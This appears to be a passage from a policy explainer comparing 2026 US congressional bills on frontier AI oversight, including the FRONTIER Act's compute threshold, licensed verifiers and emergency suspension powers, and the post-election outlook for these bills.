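| H.R. 9363 | Substitute text before the House Science Committee, June 2026 | A testing centre in the Commerce Department | A basis in statute for the centre |
| Frontier Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committees from 23 July 2026 | Licensed private verifiers and the Commerce Department | Outside checks, and emergency limits on models |
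| AI Kill Switch Act | Filed in the House by July 2026 | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Orders to slow, suspend or shut down AI products |
| Senate proposal | Under negotiation before the November elections | The federal government | Power to block unsafe models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026 | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development |

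*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is public, so a developer can work out whether a model is covered without asking the NSA, but it is a poor measure of danger if training becomes more efficient. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could exempt more models over time but could not bring in a smaller one that turned out to be dangerous. Wu warned about laws locking in this sort of mistake, and Congress could fix it by letting officials lower the threshold too.

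The bill leaves routine assessment to private organisations. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, large developers would have annual audits, and only very large ones would need continuing assessment by a verifier with a Commerce Department licence. "Very large" means revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. The newsletter's main worry is that a shortage of verifiers could delay companies much as a government queue would. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office study the verifier market every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants compulsory government review instead and says private audits alone are not enough.

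The House Science Committee's (2026) text of H.R. 9363 would require the Commerce Department to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days to house the government's own testers. Putting the center in statute would make it harder for a president to close it or quietly move its staff under the White House, but would not by itself require developers to hand over their models.

The Frontier Act provides for far more disclosure than the voluntary framework. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that developers would publish a report on each new frontier model's abilities and risks no later than its launch, but could remove trade secrets and sensitive security details. They would also have to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could choose to receive those reports. Fines would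 run up to $1 million per violation per day.

The bills differ most in how the government would stop a model. The Frontier Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, the bill defines a catastrophe as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The company could seek administrative review, but apart from constitutional claims, it could challenge a provisional order in court only on limited grounds. The Senate negotiators also planned to let companies sue after the government blocked a model. Anthropic's draft would instead make the government go to a judge before blocking one, as the Supreme Court required of Maryland's film censors in 1965. That may be too slow in an emergency. One compromise would let officials act at once but make them defend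 the order in court within a few days.

De Mooy and the Atlantic Council propose the clearest time limits. Congress could adopt De Mooy's automatic release at the end of a review and the Council's 30-day limit on emergency orders without choosing between private and government testers.

Most of the House bills would not codify the review that companies went through in 2026. The Frontier Act is closer to California's law and the Accord, because it relies on published frameworks and outside auditors. Gottheimer's proposal and the Senate talks are closer to existing federal practice. A law like the Frontier Act could therefore pass while officials kept calling developers about their launches, unless Congress also limited the other powers that make developers take those calls seriously.

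The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, rests on the view that review is not enough. Besides banning superintelligence, it would outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, and *Reason* magazine argued in November that this would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar responded to Amodei's call for a slower pace by insisting that Congress ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In November he said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

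### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. Every pending bill lapses when the old Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. The Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating the Senate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee, so Klobuchar's side will be able to ask for more.

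Democrats do not yet agree on what to ask for. Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards, and Representative Ted Lieu, who filed the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, has promised hearings. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for an independent agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. Sacks fears something close to this, although it is one new senator's platform rather than a party's bill.

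Any bill will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators, so Democrats would need substantial Republican support. Trump has most reason to veto a bill like Conner's, which would restrict his discretion. He might accept federal testing in exchange for overriding state AI laws, which the White House has wanted since at least December 2025. Amodei and many supporters of strict state laws would resist that trade. Congress could also attach a provision to the annual defence bill, which a president is usually reluctant to veto.

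From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings, which do not need the president's signature. They can summon officials and subpoena the seven-page framework, though the administration could refuse, leaving the two sides to contest it in court.
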